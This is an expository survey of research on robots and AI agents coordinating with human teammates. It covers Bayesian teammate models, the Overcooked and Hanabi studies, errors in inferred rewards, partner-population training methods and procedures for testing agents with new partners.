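Suppose the robot can signal a door before the pair commit, for example by turning its end of the table, and that it always goes to the door it signals. Habitual humans go to A with probability 0.9 whatever the signal. Followers go to the signalled door with probability 0.8. The robot considers the two types equally likely. It signals B, and the human heads for A. A habitual human would do this with probability 0.9 and a follower with probability 0.2, so

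*P(habitual | human goes to A) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82*

If the robot had signalled A and the human had gone there, the probability would only have risen to 0.53, because both types usually go to A in that case. Signalling B is therefore more informative, but it earns less on the first trip, averaging 4.5 compared with 5.1 for A. Over two trips, starting with B earns more, because the robot then averages 6.16 on the second trip, compared with 5.20 if it starts with A.

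The update compares only the types on the list. A human might instead ignore the signal and toss a coin. If the robot signals B on twenty trips and this human goes to each door ten times, the robot's belief that the human is a follower rises from 0.5 to about 0.997. The robot then expects to earn 8 per trip at B, but it earns 5. Door B is also the best response to a coin-tosser, so the confident but mistaken belief does no damage in this case.

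In larger problems, the robot can't compute the best action for every possible belief. Nikolaidis and colleagues used SARSOP, an algorithm that samples beliefs the robot could reach from its starting point and looks for good actions for those beliefs. In a demonstration of the hand-finishing task, a worker first walked to the right, which made it more likely that they wanted the right side of the box first. The robot kept still. The worker then moved to the left, and once the robot's belief was firm enough, it moved the box to the left as well.

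*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) combines a belief about the human teammate with search during the task. In its game, a person steers a robot across a frozen lake with holes and slippery squares, and fog makes some squares harder to judge. After the person chooses a move, the robot can carry it out, block it or make a different move. The robot does not know how willing the person is to accept its interventions.

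It represents this willingness with beta distributions, which are easy to update because they work like counts. For example, a robot might start with one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary refusal. After three real acceptances and one real refusal, it would estimate the probability of acceptance as 4/6, or 0.67.

To choose an action, the robot uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many games from the current state. For each game, it samples the person's willingness to accept interventions from its belief, then uses that value to decide whether the simulated person accepts one. A simulated person who refuses usually makes a sensible move but sometimes a random one. The search runs more simulations of actions that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. When time runs out, the robot takes the action with the best average score, then updates its belief from the real person's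 response.

Natarajan and colleagues ran a study with 28 people and analysed the data from 25. Teams scored significantly higher with this robot than with one that followed a fixed rule for intervening, and 68% of participants preferred this robot. But the fixed rule differed from the search in several ways, and the researchers compared the search with and without its human model only in simulation, so we can't tell from the study with people how much the model contributed.

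### When an error costs something

In the one-move door game, an error in the model matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of 0.625, where the robot's best response changes. If *p* is the true probability that the human goes to A, the robot's expected reward is 6*p* for going to A and 10(1 − *p*) for going to B, so such an error lowers its expected reward by |16*p* − 10| per trip.

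Suppose the estimate is 0.7, so the robot goes to A and expects 4.2. If the true probability is 0.6, it earns 3.6 when it could have earned 4, a loss of 0.4. If the true probability is 0.3, it earns 1.8 when it could have earned 7, a loss of 5.2. In the second case, if the robot compared its earnings with the 4.2 it expected, it would see a shortfall of only 2.4. It could work out the full loss here from the human's choices, but in a longer task it would not know how the human would have responded to a different action.

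Larger tasks add another difficulty, because the robot picks the plan with the highest estimated value, and a plan may rank highest only because the model overrates it. A robot that picks a plan for this reason is exploiting errors in its model. If a thousand plans are all worth 5, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 8.2 on average but will earn 5. With only ten plans, it would appear to be worth about 6.5. Searching more plans with the same model can therefore make the robot's prediction for its chosen plan less accurate.

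### The Overcooked experiments of 2019

Carroll and colleagues wanted to know whether even a crude human model would be better than none. In their version of Overcooked, two cooks make soups that each need three onions and 20 time steps of cooking. The pair receives a reward of 20 when either cook serves a soup. Each cook can move in four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

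The researchers designed most of the five kitchens to cause particular difficulties. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver the soup. Coordination Ring is a loop in which the cooks block each other if they go round in opposite directions. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them round it, but this isn't obvious.

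The team recorded pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. After discarding incomplete and very poor games, they had 12 to 17 recordings per kitchen, with about 16 in most. They divided these at random into two sets and trained a clone on each. They used one clone as the training partner and kept the other, the proxy human, for testing. In the first three kitchens, most clones scored about as well when paired with copies of themselves as an average person did. The clones did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

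The researchers compared six agents:

| Agent | How it chooses its actions |
|---|---|
| Self-play | Learns with copies of itself |
| Population | Learns with two other agents that are also learning |
| Joint planner | Plans for both cooks and replans after each step |
| Clone-trained | Learns with the training clone |
| Clone-based planner | Plans against the training clone's most probable actions |
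| Clone | Copies recorded human play |

They also trained an agent directly with the proxy to show how well the same learning method could do with a perfect model. Each game lasted 400 steps, and the learned agents' scores were averages over 100 games and five training runs.

The self-play and population agents scored very well with partners like themselves, but when paired with the proxy they struggled to match even the clone's score. The clone-trained agent did much better and came closer to the agent with the perfect model. Since both of those agents used the same learning method, the difference between their scores shows how much the clone's errors lowered performance.

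Planning was feasible in only two kitchens. The joint planner modelled its partner as moving optimally, and its score fell sharply when it played with the slower proxy. A planner given the proxy's true policy did much better. But the clone-based planner often got stuck and earned little or nothing for the rest of the game, even though the learned agent did well with the same clone.

Carroll and colleagues attribute this to a simplification in their planning experiments, where they made every agent choose its actions deterministically to keep the search manageable. If two deterministic agents without memory return to an earlier state, they repeat everything that followed it and get stuck in a loop. The learned agent trained with a clone that sampled its actions from a probability distribution, so it met many more situations and learned to respond to them. Randomness also breaks loops. If one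 partner has a 10% chance of doing something different at each step, a loop has about a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 steps. The result is therefore better evidence against deterministic predictions than against planning in general.

Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of three agents. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the self-play and population agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Across all five, its advantage over each was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01 against self-play and *p* < 0.01 against the population agent). In some cases, people scored significantly more with the clone-trained agent than human pairs did.

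Before this analysis, the team removed 41 games because the recordings were broken or the participants were not cooperating, for instance by repeatedly getting in the agent's way to test it. With these games included, the advantage over self-play was no longer quite significant (*p* = 0.06).

The advantage was smaller with real people than with the proxy. The training clone probably resembled the proxy more than it resembled a new person, since both clones came from the same set of recordings and used the same kind of network. Real people also adapted to the agents. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population agents kept to one route to the serving area even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to move. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helped those agents most, because the clone-trained agent needed less accommodation. Neither the proxy nor the training clone could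 learn like this, so the clone-trained agent had never been able to exploit a partner's adaptation during training.

Another possible explanation is that the clone helped only because its random behaviour exposed the agent to more situations. The researchers think this is unlikely, because the population agent should have had the same benefit but still did poorly. However, the population had only three agents, so this was a weak test. A better test is to train with larger and more varied partner populations, which the next section covers.

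### Planning for a wider range of behaviour

*Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) builds the variety into the human model itself. In its task, a human and a robot share a grid of 12 squares with two broken devices. To repair a device, both must work on it at the same time, and the human must first fetch a component from the toolbox. The robot also has to service a third device alone. It doesn't know which broken device the human would rather repair first.

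You et al. had no recordings, so they derived the human's behaviour from the goal. This is difficult in a collaborative task because what the human should do depends on what the robot will do, which they had not yet computed. They therefore first calculated the value of every pair of actions as if the human controlled both bodies. They then removed the human's control of the robot and assumed that the human was noisily rational, with a temperature *T* that sets the amount of noise. At *T* = 0, the human takes only the best actions.

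The researchers stored the resulting behaviour as a network of up to 600 nodes, each with its own action probabilities. The robot planned over a belief about which node the human was in and which device the human preferred. The table gives the percentage of games in which the team finished the job, using the largest network tested at each temperature. The simulated humans behaved quite erratically (*T* = 0.5).

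| Robot's policy | Simulated humans | Ten real people |
|---|---|---|
| Its half of a joint plan | 0% | – |
| Best response to one pair of deterministic humans | 3% | – |
| Best response to the noisy model, *T* = 0 | 14% | 16% |
| Best response to the noisy model, *T* = 0.3 | 79% | 81% |
| Best response to the noisy model, *T* = 0.5 | 87% | 75% |

The second row is an average over 50 robot policies, each the best response to a different pair of simulated humans. A robot that succeeded only with its own pair would have scored 2%, so these policies were almost useless with any other pair.

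Each of the ten participants played eight rounds with each of the three robots in the lower half of the table. People often forgot to pick up a component and had to go back for it. The *T* = 0 model did not include this mistake, so the robot using it got stuck. The other two robots usually recovered, although nobody had programmed this particular error into the planner. No participant chose the *T* = 0 robot as the one they were most comfortable with.

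The difference between 81% and 75% is about five rounds out of 80, so it doesn't show that 0.3 is the better setting. The evidence against the narrow model is much stronger. But a wider model takes longer to compute, even for a grid this small. The total time on a laptop rose from under two minutes at *T* = 0 to 38 minutes at *T* = 0.3 and 108 minutes at *T* = 0.5. The robot also needs a larger network when the human is noisier. With only 200 nodes, it succeeded with 71% of simulated humans at *T* = 0.3 but 53% at *T* = 0.5.

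### Errors in an inferred reward

Some robots also use a human model to infer what the person wants, and then maximise the inferred reward. If the model is wrong, the robot may pursue the wrong goal, and better planning will only make it pursue that goal more effectively.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this in *Human irrationality*, using simulated people with various biases. When the robot knew which bias a person had, the bias sometimes made the reward harder to infer and sometimes easier. Wrongly assuming that the person was noisily rational did far more harm than the biases did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't consider a larger one further away. A robot that assumes the person considered both will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

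In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan said that even a tiny error in the human model can have a catastrophic effect on the inferred reward if the error is "just in the right place". Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) present the theory in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They assume the robot picks the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most probable, and they measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

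The negative result applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recordings. However small an error we allow in the model, some possible human stays within that error in every state but has a reward far from the one the robot infers. Each recorded action was also the most likely one for that human. The squared distance between the parameters of the two rewards is more than half the largest distance possible.

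The proof changes the human's behaviour only at the recorded actions. Suppose a person can choose any number between 0 and 1, and the robot has recorded the choice 0.9. Suppose also that people with one particular extreme preference are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in a band a trillionth wide around 0.9. They still choose a number in that band only about once in a thousand times, so the model is almost exactly right about them. But the recorded choice is in the band, so the robot would infer the extreme preference if it had the true model, whereas with the assumed model it infers an ordinary liking for high numbers.

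Real people are unlikely to behave like this, and Hong and colleagues also prove a positive result. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that if an action becomes less attractive as a parameter increases, it can't become more attractive again as the parameter increases further. Under this condition,

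*expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × D*

where *D* is the model's average divergence from the human's behaviour in the states the human visits, and *c* measures how strongly concave the function is. If *D* falls by a factor of 100, the limit on the distance between the true and inferred parameters falls by a factor of 10.

This gives designers a reason to improve their models, but a better model can lower the bound on the error without reducing the error itself. The bound may also be very high. For a person who misjudges the effects of their actions, the paper's bound on *D* contains the factor 1/(1 − *γ*)², where *γ* is the discount factor. This factor is 10,000 when *γ* is 0.99. The theorem also assumes that the recordings are enough to identify a single reward, but in the door example a weak preference and a strong one fitted equally well. Dragan said in her talk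 that the concavity condition is probably not quite true of people.

The experiments were more encouraging. In simulated grids and a moon-landing game, larger biases led to larger errors in the inferred reward, with no sudden jumps. The researchers then recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a clone on their combined data. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching a landing pad off to one side. As the researchers moved the robot's model in steps from a near-optimal player towards the clone, its estimate of the pad's position improved. But the test had only one unknown parameter, and every model was a mixture of the near-optimal player and the clone, which was treated as the correct model. A designer who doesn't know the correct model may make quite different kinds of errors.

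### Whether people play the same way with an AI

A model trained on pairs of people may also fail because people play differently with a machine. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) provides some evidence of this from the card game Hanabi. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can give hints about the colour or number of the cards they see. Experienced players read more into a hint than its literal content, and may, for instance, take it as a suggestion to play the card.

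For each card played, the researchers calculated the probability that it would fail, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. If a card has eight equally likely identities and three are playable, the probability of failure is 5/8. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. If the shuffle is fair and the player uses only what the game reveals, a nonzero gap over many games means the partner's choices carried information beyond their literal content.

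| Who played the cards | Literal probability of failure | Actual failure rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| People with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| People with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| AI agents with AI agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

Full, Intentional and Outer are rule-based programs from a 2017 study. Full and Intentional choose hints to prompt particular actions from the human, while Outer chooses them only to be informative. Across all three, the gap for human players was 16.4 points.

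We can't attribute the whole difference between 26.2 and 16.4 to the presence of a machine. The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes its own conventions. Different people played with the AI partners, and two of them made 53% of the human plays. The comparison between programs is more reliable because the 2017 study assigned a program at random for each game. Among people who played with both programs being compared, the gap was 16 to 20 points higher with Full or Intentional than with Outer.

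However, the first column of figures shows that people took similar literal risks with all three programs. They failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full, and Outer's hints pointed to playable cards less often. So people may have read the hints in much the same way each time and done poorly when the hints did not mean what they expected.

In human pairs, cards that no hint had pointed to failed 22.3% of the time, although their literal probability of failure was 68.5%. With AI partners, they failed 84.3% of the time, compared with a literal 72.2%. People may have relied on conventions that their AI partners did not share, though the data can't confirm this. Whatever the reason, a clone of human pairs could learn to play such cards because they usually succeed with a human partner. A robot trained with that clone would not learn how people behave after its hints repeatedly mislead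 them.

Fukushima and colleagues tested agents trained to interpret each other's choices at several levels. They found gaps of up to 21.7 points between copies of the same program, so the gap doesn't measure how human a player is. A larger gap also doesn't always mean better play. Full's own plays had a gap of 16.9 points and failed 15.4% of the time, while Intentional and Outer played almost only safe cards and almost never failed.

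### Signs that a robot is exploiting its model

The most direct sign of a wrong model is that the robot keeps scoring lower than it predicts. Before trying the robot with people, builders can check for this by training several clones on separate sets of recordings and testing the robot with the ones it was not trained with. A lower score is not conclusive, because the new clone may be a worse cook. To find out, builders can train a second robot directly with the new clone, like Carroll and colleagues' agent with the perfect model. If the second robot scores well with that clone and the original does not, the original depends on something peculiar to its own training partner.

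Builders can also compare how accurately the model predicts people in games with the robot and in new recordings of human pairs. If accuracy drops mainly after actions the robot has come to favour, the search or the training has probably led the robot into situations where the model is wrong. A similar check is to make the model's behaviour slightly more random. A robot that tolerates ordinary mistakes should lose only a little reward, but one that depends on exact predictions may fail completely, as You and colleagues' robots with the narrowest models did.

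Visible signs in the robot's behaviour can include repeating the same few moves or waiting for something that the human never does. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited for people to deliver soup from it, while the people had gone to fill the bottom one. A robot may also do very little because the human in its model is good at the task. Testing it with a less capable partner would show whether it has learned to do its share.

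As a remedy, Carroll and colleagues propose recording people playing with the current robot, retraining the human model on those games, computing a new policy and repeating. Each round gives the model data on the situations the robot actually creates. The process has to be repeated because the new policy may expose new errors in the model. Builders should also look at how scores change over successive games with the same person. If the robot's shortfall shrinks while its policy stays fixed, the person may be learning to work around it.

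## Training and testing with many possible teammates

A robot that trains with one teammate model can come to depend on that model's errors. Since 2021, the main response has been to train the robot with a large and varied set of partners, called a *partner population*, to earn the highest average reward across the set. The partners are usually simulated, so the designers need no recordings of people. The aim is *zero-shot coordination*, which means playing well with a new partner from the first game, without further training.

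### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Fictitious Co-Play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). Yu, Gao and colleagues describe its two stages in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023). In the first stage, the designers train several pairs of agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point. Each pair may settle on its own convention, such as going clockwise round a loop-shaped kitchen. From each pair, the designers keep the fully trained partner and two versions of it saved earlier in training, which are clumsier and so stand in for less skilled people. Twelve pairs give a pool of 36 partners.

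A new agent then plays a long series of games, each with a partner drawn at random from the pool. The partners no longer learn. The agent looks for the policy with the highest average score:

*π_R\* = argmax Σ_i q_i × J(π_R, π_i)*

Here *J(π_R, π_i)* is the expected total reward when the robot plays with partner *i*, and *q_i* is the probability of drawing that partner.

An agent trained this way scores lower than a self-play agent when paired with copies of itself, but much higher when paired with unfamiliar teammates. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, measured both effects in the Overcooked kitchen Counter Circuit. Self-play agents averaged 158 with copies of themselves and 32 with agents from other training runs. Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 103 with copies of themselves and 107 with agents from other runs.

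### Why the result is still a best response

The formula looks like a departure from the two-step method, but the robot is still computing a best response to a fixed model. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, write the whole population into the transition function:

*T_pool(s′ | s, a) = Σ_i q_i Σ_h π_i(h | s) × T(s′ | s, a, h)*

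This is the same sum that treated one human as part of the environment, with an extra average over partners. It is exact for the first step of a game. After that, the robot has to update the probabilities *q_i* from what the partner does, as it would with a worker of unknown type. Agents trained with a population therefore usually have a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

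Suppose a pool for the door game has five partners, three who always go to A and two who always go to B. On a single trip, going to A earns the robot 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 on average, and going to B earns it 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the robot goes to B and earns nothing with three of the five partners.

This choice depends on how many copies of each partner the pool contains. If training produces one more partner who always goes to A, then A is worth 4 and B about 3.3, so the robot starts with A, even though the extra partner adds no new behaviour. The probabilities *q_i* amount to a forecast of which partners the robot will meet, whether or not the designers intended this.

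### Preferences missing from the pool

Yu and colleagues built a kitchen, Distant Tomato, to show that Fictitious Co-Play can leave out strategies people use. The cooks can fill orders for soup made from three onions or three tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra steps, so every partner in the pool learned to cook only onion soup, and so did the agent trained with them. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent ruined the plan by adding onions to the pot, because a mixed soup is worth nothing.

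The agent had responded sensibly to its pool of partners. But those partners had all learned, with varying skill, to maximise the game's reward, whereas some people make tomato soup because they like it. Using a larger number of random starting points would not have helped much, because onion soup is the better strategy from any of them.

The researchers' remedy, *hidden-utility self-play*, gives each simulated partner a private reward:

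*R_w = w_1 × φ_1 + w_2 × φ_2 + …*

Each *φ* counts an event, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weights *w* are random. The partner learns to maximise this private reward while its companion maximises the game's reward. The designers then keep a subset of the resulting partners, chosen so that their event counts differ as much as possible. They fill the other half of the pool with partners that pursue the game's reward.

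Keeping near-duplicates increased the pool from 36 partners to 54, but the agent's scores with proxy humans fell significantly in two of three kitchens. Yu and colleagues conclude that duplicates can hurt generalisation, as the door example suggests, because duplicates shift the average.

The difference between the methods was largest with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots. With this partner, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 16, two other population agents scored 20 and 23, and the hidden-utility agent scored 278.

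Sixty volunteers then played in five groups, one for each kitchen. They first played freely and ranked the agents by how much they helped, and later tried to score as highly as possible. The volunteers clearly preferred the hidden-utility agent. In Distant Tomato, it was the only agent that ever added tomatoes to a person's half-filled tomato pot, which it did 1.41 times on average. It spoiled such pots 0.21 times on average, compared with about 0.4 for the others. This flexibility barely lowered scores when people cooked onions. Pairs with the hidden-utility agent scored 340, compared with 325 to 344 for pairs with the other agents.

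Yu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed human policy, some private reward exists under which that policy is part of an equilibrium. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that random weights on a short, manually written list of events will produce that reward. It also doesn't cover people who adapt to the robot.

### Variety from blocked states

Kang and colleagues get varied partners without a list of events. They pick a state of the game at random and penalise the partner for coming near it, so the partner has to find another way to do the task. In a loop-shaped kitchen, a penalty on one square may make it go round in the opposite direction. The penalised reward is

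*R̃ = R − α × Σ 1 / (distance to the blocked state + ε)*

where the sum runs over the blocked states, *α* sets the size of the penalty and *ε* prevents division by zero. The partner knows which states are blocked. The agent in training does not, and it plays half its games with such partners and half with copies of itself.

Some states are essential, such as the one in which a cook picks up a plate, and a partner that avoids them is useless. The algorithm therefore estimates how much blocking each state reduces the reward, and gradually samples the states with the largest reductions less often. When the researchers sampled all states equally instead, the agent's score with partners from other training runs in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 119. Without any partners that had blocked states, it fell to 38.

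The table gives the average scores that agents earned with partners from separate training runs of the same method.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 160 |

In one study, 40 people played 60-second games without knowing which agent they had. The state-blocking agent scored highest in all five standard kitchens, with the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for smooth coordination. Part of its lead may be because Kang and colleagues tuned their own method's settings for each environment and ran the rival methods from those methods' official code.

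### Inferring the partner during play

A larger pool of partners helps only if the agent learns to tell them apart. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that training often produces a static generalist, a policy that does fairly well with every partner but doesn't adapt to any of them. They illustrate this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob gains a point if he guesses the number correctly, loses a point if he guesses wrong, and scores zero if he passes. He then learns the number.

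If Alice gives each number its own letter, there are 24 possible codes. Bob could pass the first three times he meets a new letter, and would then know the whole code. This strategy would earn him at least 13 points out of 16, whichever code Alice used. So an adaptive policy is the best response to the mixture under the existing average-reward objective. In the experiment, though, the learning algorithm failed to find the adaptive policy, and a single agent trained with the whole pool fell further behind as the pool grew.

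Ni and colleagues therefore train several specialists. They group the partners by how well they play together:

*similarity of pairs A and B = (score of A1 with B2 + score of B1 with A2) / (score of A1 with A2 + score of B1 with B2)*

The value is near one if the two pairs can swap members without loss. A clustering algorithm sorts the pool into groups, and the designers train one best response for each group.

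The agent chooses among the specialists using what psychologists call *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others intend. Its neural networks predict the partner's next subgoal, such as fetching an onion. One network was trained on all the partners, and each of the others on one group. During a game, the agent finds the group network whose predictions have stayed closest to the general network's, and acts as the specialist for that group.

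When paired with ten unfamiliar simulated partners, this agent matched or beat the single best response in six of seven kitchens. When the agents could see only part of the kitchen, it did so in all seven. In Counter Circuit, both methods improved as the pool grew from 5 partners to 75, but the specialists improved more. Ni and colleagues did not test the agent with people.

#### Partners who change strategy

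People may also change their approach in the middle of a game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, an agent that allows for this. The researchers first record games among simulated partners and train a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses a stretch of play into a few numbers and uses them to predict the player's next actions. These numbers form a *latent strategy*, an unobserved summary of how the partner is currently playing. The researchers then cluster the strategies, generate training partners from each cluster, and train one agent that receives the label of its partner's cluster and learns a different response to each cluster.

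With a new partner, the agent doesn't know the label. It gives every cluster a weight and updates the weights after each action:

*w̃_c = w_c × exp(−η × loss_c), rescaled to sum to one*

*new w_c = (1 − α) × w̃_c + α / K*

The loss is large when cluster *c* gave a low probability to what the partner did. The parameter *η* sets the speed of learning, and *K* is the number of clusters. When *η* = 1, the first line is Bayes' rule. The second line is the *fixed-share* step, which returns a little weight to every cluster so that no weight drops to nearly zero.

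Suppose the human in the door game goes to A with probability 0.9 under one strategy and 0.1 under the other. The human goes to A ten times, then switches to B. With Bayes' rule alone, the ten trips to A raise the odds on the first strategy to about 3.5 billion to one, so the human must go to B eleven times before the robot favours the second. With *α* = 0.05, two trips to B are enough.

Fixed-share has a bound on *regret*, the extra loss the agent incurs compared with the best sequence of clusters chosen in hindsight. If the partner switches only a few times, the average regret per step shrinks as the game gets longer. Li and colleagues take this to mean that with a partner whose strategy is new, the agent does no worse than the best response to the closest known strategy. But the loss in the bound measures how well the agent predicts the partner's actions, and the strategy that best predicts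 a partner is not always the one whose best response earns the most reward with that partner.

The researchers compared TALENTS with GAMMA, which also generates partners from an autoencoder but does not sort them into types, and with a single best response to the population. They used harder kitchens than the standard ones, with two recipes and time limits. These are the average scores with 12 unfamiliar simulated partners when all three agents had trained on a population with varied preferences:

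| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

Li and colleagues suggest that in Forced Coordination, TALENTS trained too often with unhelpful partners and so rarely received a reward. In another test, they replaced the simulated partner halfway through the game. A version of TALENTS without the fixed-share step did not detect the change and scored less in the second half.

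They also recruited 119 people, each of whom played for four minutes with each of the three agents in one kitchen. The agents could act ten times a second, but people manage three or four actions a second, so the researchers slowed the agents down. Teams scored significantly more with TALENTS than with either of the other agents. People rated TALENTS significantly higher than the single best response for fluency and trustworthiness, but not significantly higher than GAMMA.

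#### Distinct skills

Ahmad and colleagues divide the agent itself into two levels. A manager watches the game and picks one of five or six skills, and a controller chooses the individual moves for that skill. In earlier designs of this kind, the skills often became copies of one another. The researchers therefore pay the controller a bonus equal to

*KL( π(a | s, z) ‖ π(a | s) )*

which measures how far the action probabilities under skill *z* differ from the average over all skills. If every skill leads to the same behaviour, the bonus is zero.

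Paired with a proxy human, the agent outscored Fictitious Co-Play in all five standard kitchens, for example by 149 to 119 in Cramped Room and by 44 to 38 in Counter Circuit. Twenty-four people then played with it and with an older two-level agent, HiPT, in sessions of about 20 minutes. The new agent's mean score was higher in every kitchen, for example 118 against 80 in Cramped Room and 35 against 20 in Forced Coordination. The paper reports an improvement of 22% to 47%, but the means in its table give about 30% to 75%. The table doesn't show how much scores varied between people, so it's hard to tell how reliable the smaller differences are.

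### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

All these methods assume that an agent must meet many kinds of partner in order to work with strangers. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues challenged this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). They trained one agent by self-play, but in a new, computer-generated kitchen each time. The objective is

*J(π) = average over kitchens m of S(π, π; m)*

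where *S* is the score in kitchen *m* when both cooks follow policy *π*. The agent never meets anybody but itself, and nobody builds a model of a teammate. According to Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, it nevertheless coordinated well with people it had never met. One plausible reason is that an agent can't memorise a fixed routine if the pots and onions keep moving, so it has to watch what its partner is doing.

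Later evidence is mixed. When Kang and colleagues reran the method, agents from separate training runs scored 52 together in Counter Circuit, compared with 107 for Fictitious Co-Play. They also scored lower in Cramped Room (219 to 227) and Forced Coordination (81 to 140), but slightly higher in Coordination Ring (175 to 166). These scores are between artificial agents, so they don't contradict the results with people, but they suggest that agents trained in varied kitchens still keep some private conventions.

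Zhang and colleagues found such conventions in a simpler task. Two agents on a grid earn a reward only if both reach the same goal, out of two, and stay there, much like the pair at the two doors. An agent trained by self-play with varied goal positions handled new positions well but new partners less well. When both were new, it earned about half as much as an agent trained with varied positions and partners.

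That agent is Cross-Environment Co-Play, or CECP. The designers train several self-play agents across generated kitchens, then freeze them, together with earlier versions, as a partner pool. A new agent trains with random partners in random kitchens:

*J(π) = average over kitchens m and partners π_p of S(π, π_p; m)*

Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two kinds of variety without much success. CECP also trains the network to predict the next state of the game from the history and its own action. The next state depends on what the partner does, so predicting it well requires some anticipation of the partner. Without this second task, CECP agents scored clearly lower when paired with agents from other training runs.

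So the agent still has a teammate model, although nobody designs it separately and the agent doesn't plan with it. CECP's predictions matched people's movements more often than chance, and more often for pairs that scored well. Its internal state also carried information about the partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot held two onions and the right pot held one. The agent tended to put its onion into the nearer, right-hand pot when its partner was well trained, but with a poorly trained partner it tended to fill the upper pot, which at least got one soup cooking.

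In the study with people, 73 participants each played six 200-step games in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, one with each of six agents in random order. CECP scored significantly higher than all five other agents, which included Fictitious Co-Play and cross-environment self-play. Four of those five had trained only in the kitchen where they were tested, which CECP had never trained in. Participants also rated CECP as more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in the way than the other agents.

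The comparison with cross-environment self-play shows that CECP's two additions, partner variety and next-state prediction, together improve play with people. It doesn't show how much each contributes, because no participant played with a version that had only one of them. Unusually varied partners don't explain CECP's success either. On a measure of how differently partners act in the same state, its pool averaged 0.30 in the standard kitchens, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31. CoMeDi, a method that trains partners to have different conventions, reached 0.43 but scored lower than CECP with people.

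CECP and state blocking each outperformed earlier methods, but neither study tested the other's agent. None of the studies with human participants described here included an agent trained with a clone of human players, so they don't show whether a large simulated population is better than a modest amount of human data.

### A test procedure

The cheapest useful test pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. Researchers call this *cross-play*. If runs A and B each produce a first and a second player, the cross-play score is

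*(score of A1 with B2 + score of B1 with A2) / 2*

averaged over many pairs of runs. A large drop from the self-play score reveals private conventions. A small drop is not enough, however. One population method in Kang and colleagues' tests scored 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play in Forced Coordination, so its agents were equally poor with everyone. Agents from the same method can also share a blind spot. In Distant Tomato, Fictitious Co-Play agents could do very well together, because they would all be making onion soup.

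The next partners should therefore come from outside the method. They can be agents trained by other methods, early versions with little skill, and scripts with strong preferences, like the one that only handled tomatoes. These partners help find a specific weakness and confirm that a repair worked, but they can't show how common the weakness will be among people, and they include only the preferences that somebody thought of. Swapping partners halfway through a game tests whether the agent detects a change.

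Proxy humans bring in some real behaviour if the designers train them on recordings not used elsewhere. An agent that scores well with them can handle the typical moves of the people in those recordings. But there may be few recordings. Zhang and colleagues trained their test proxies on five recorded games in most kitchens and three in Forced Coordination. Yu and colleagues compared such proxies with real people and found that the proxies covered only a narrow part of human play. This may be why their hidden-utility agent was barely ahead when paired with proxies in the onion-only kitchens.

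Testing an agent in unseen layouts shows whether it has learned to cook with a partner or only to work in one particular room. Zhang and colleagues used 100 generated kitchens, and every method trained on a single kitchen failed in them. Their generator moves the onions, pots and serving area and changes the orientation of the room. Success in these kitchens doesn't show that an agent can handle a new recipe or a different kind of task. Researchers should also run this test with new partners, since an agent may cope with a new layout or a new partner but fail when it faces both.

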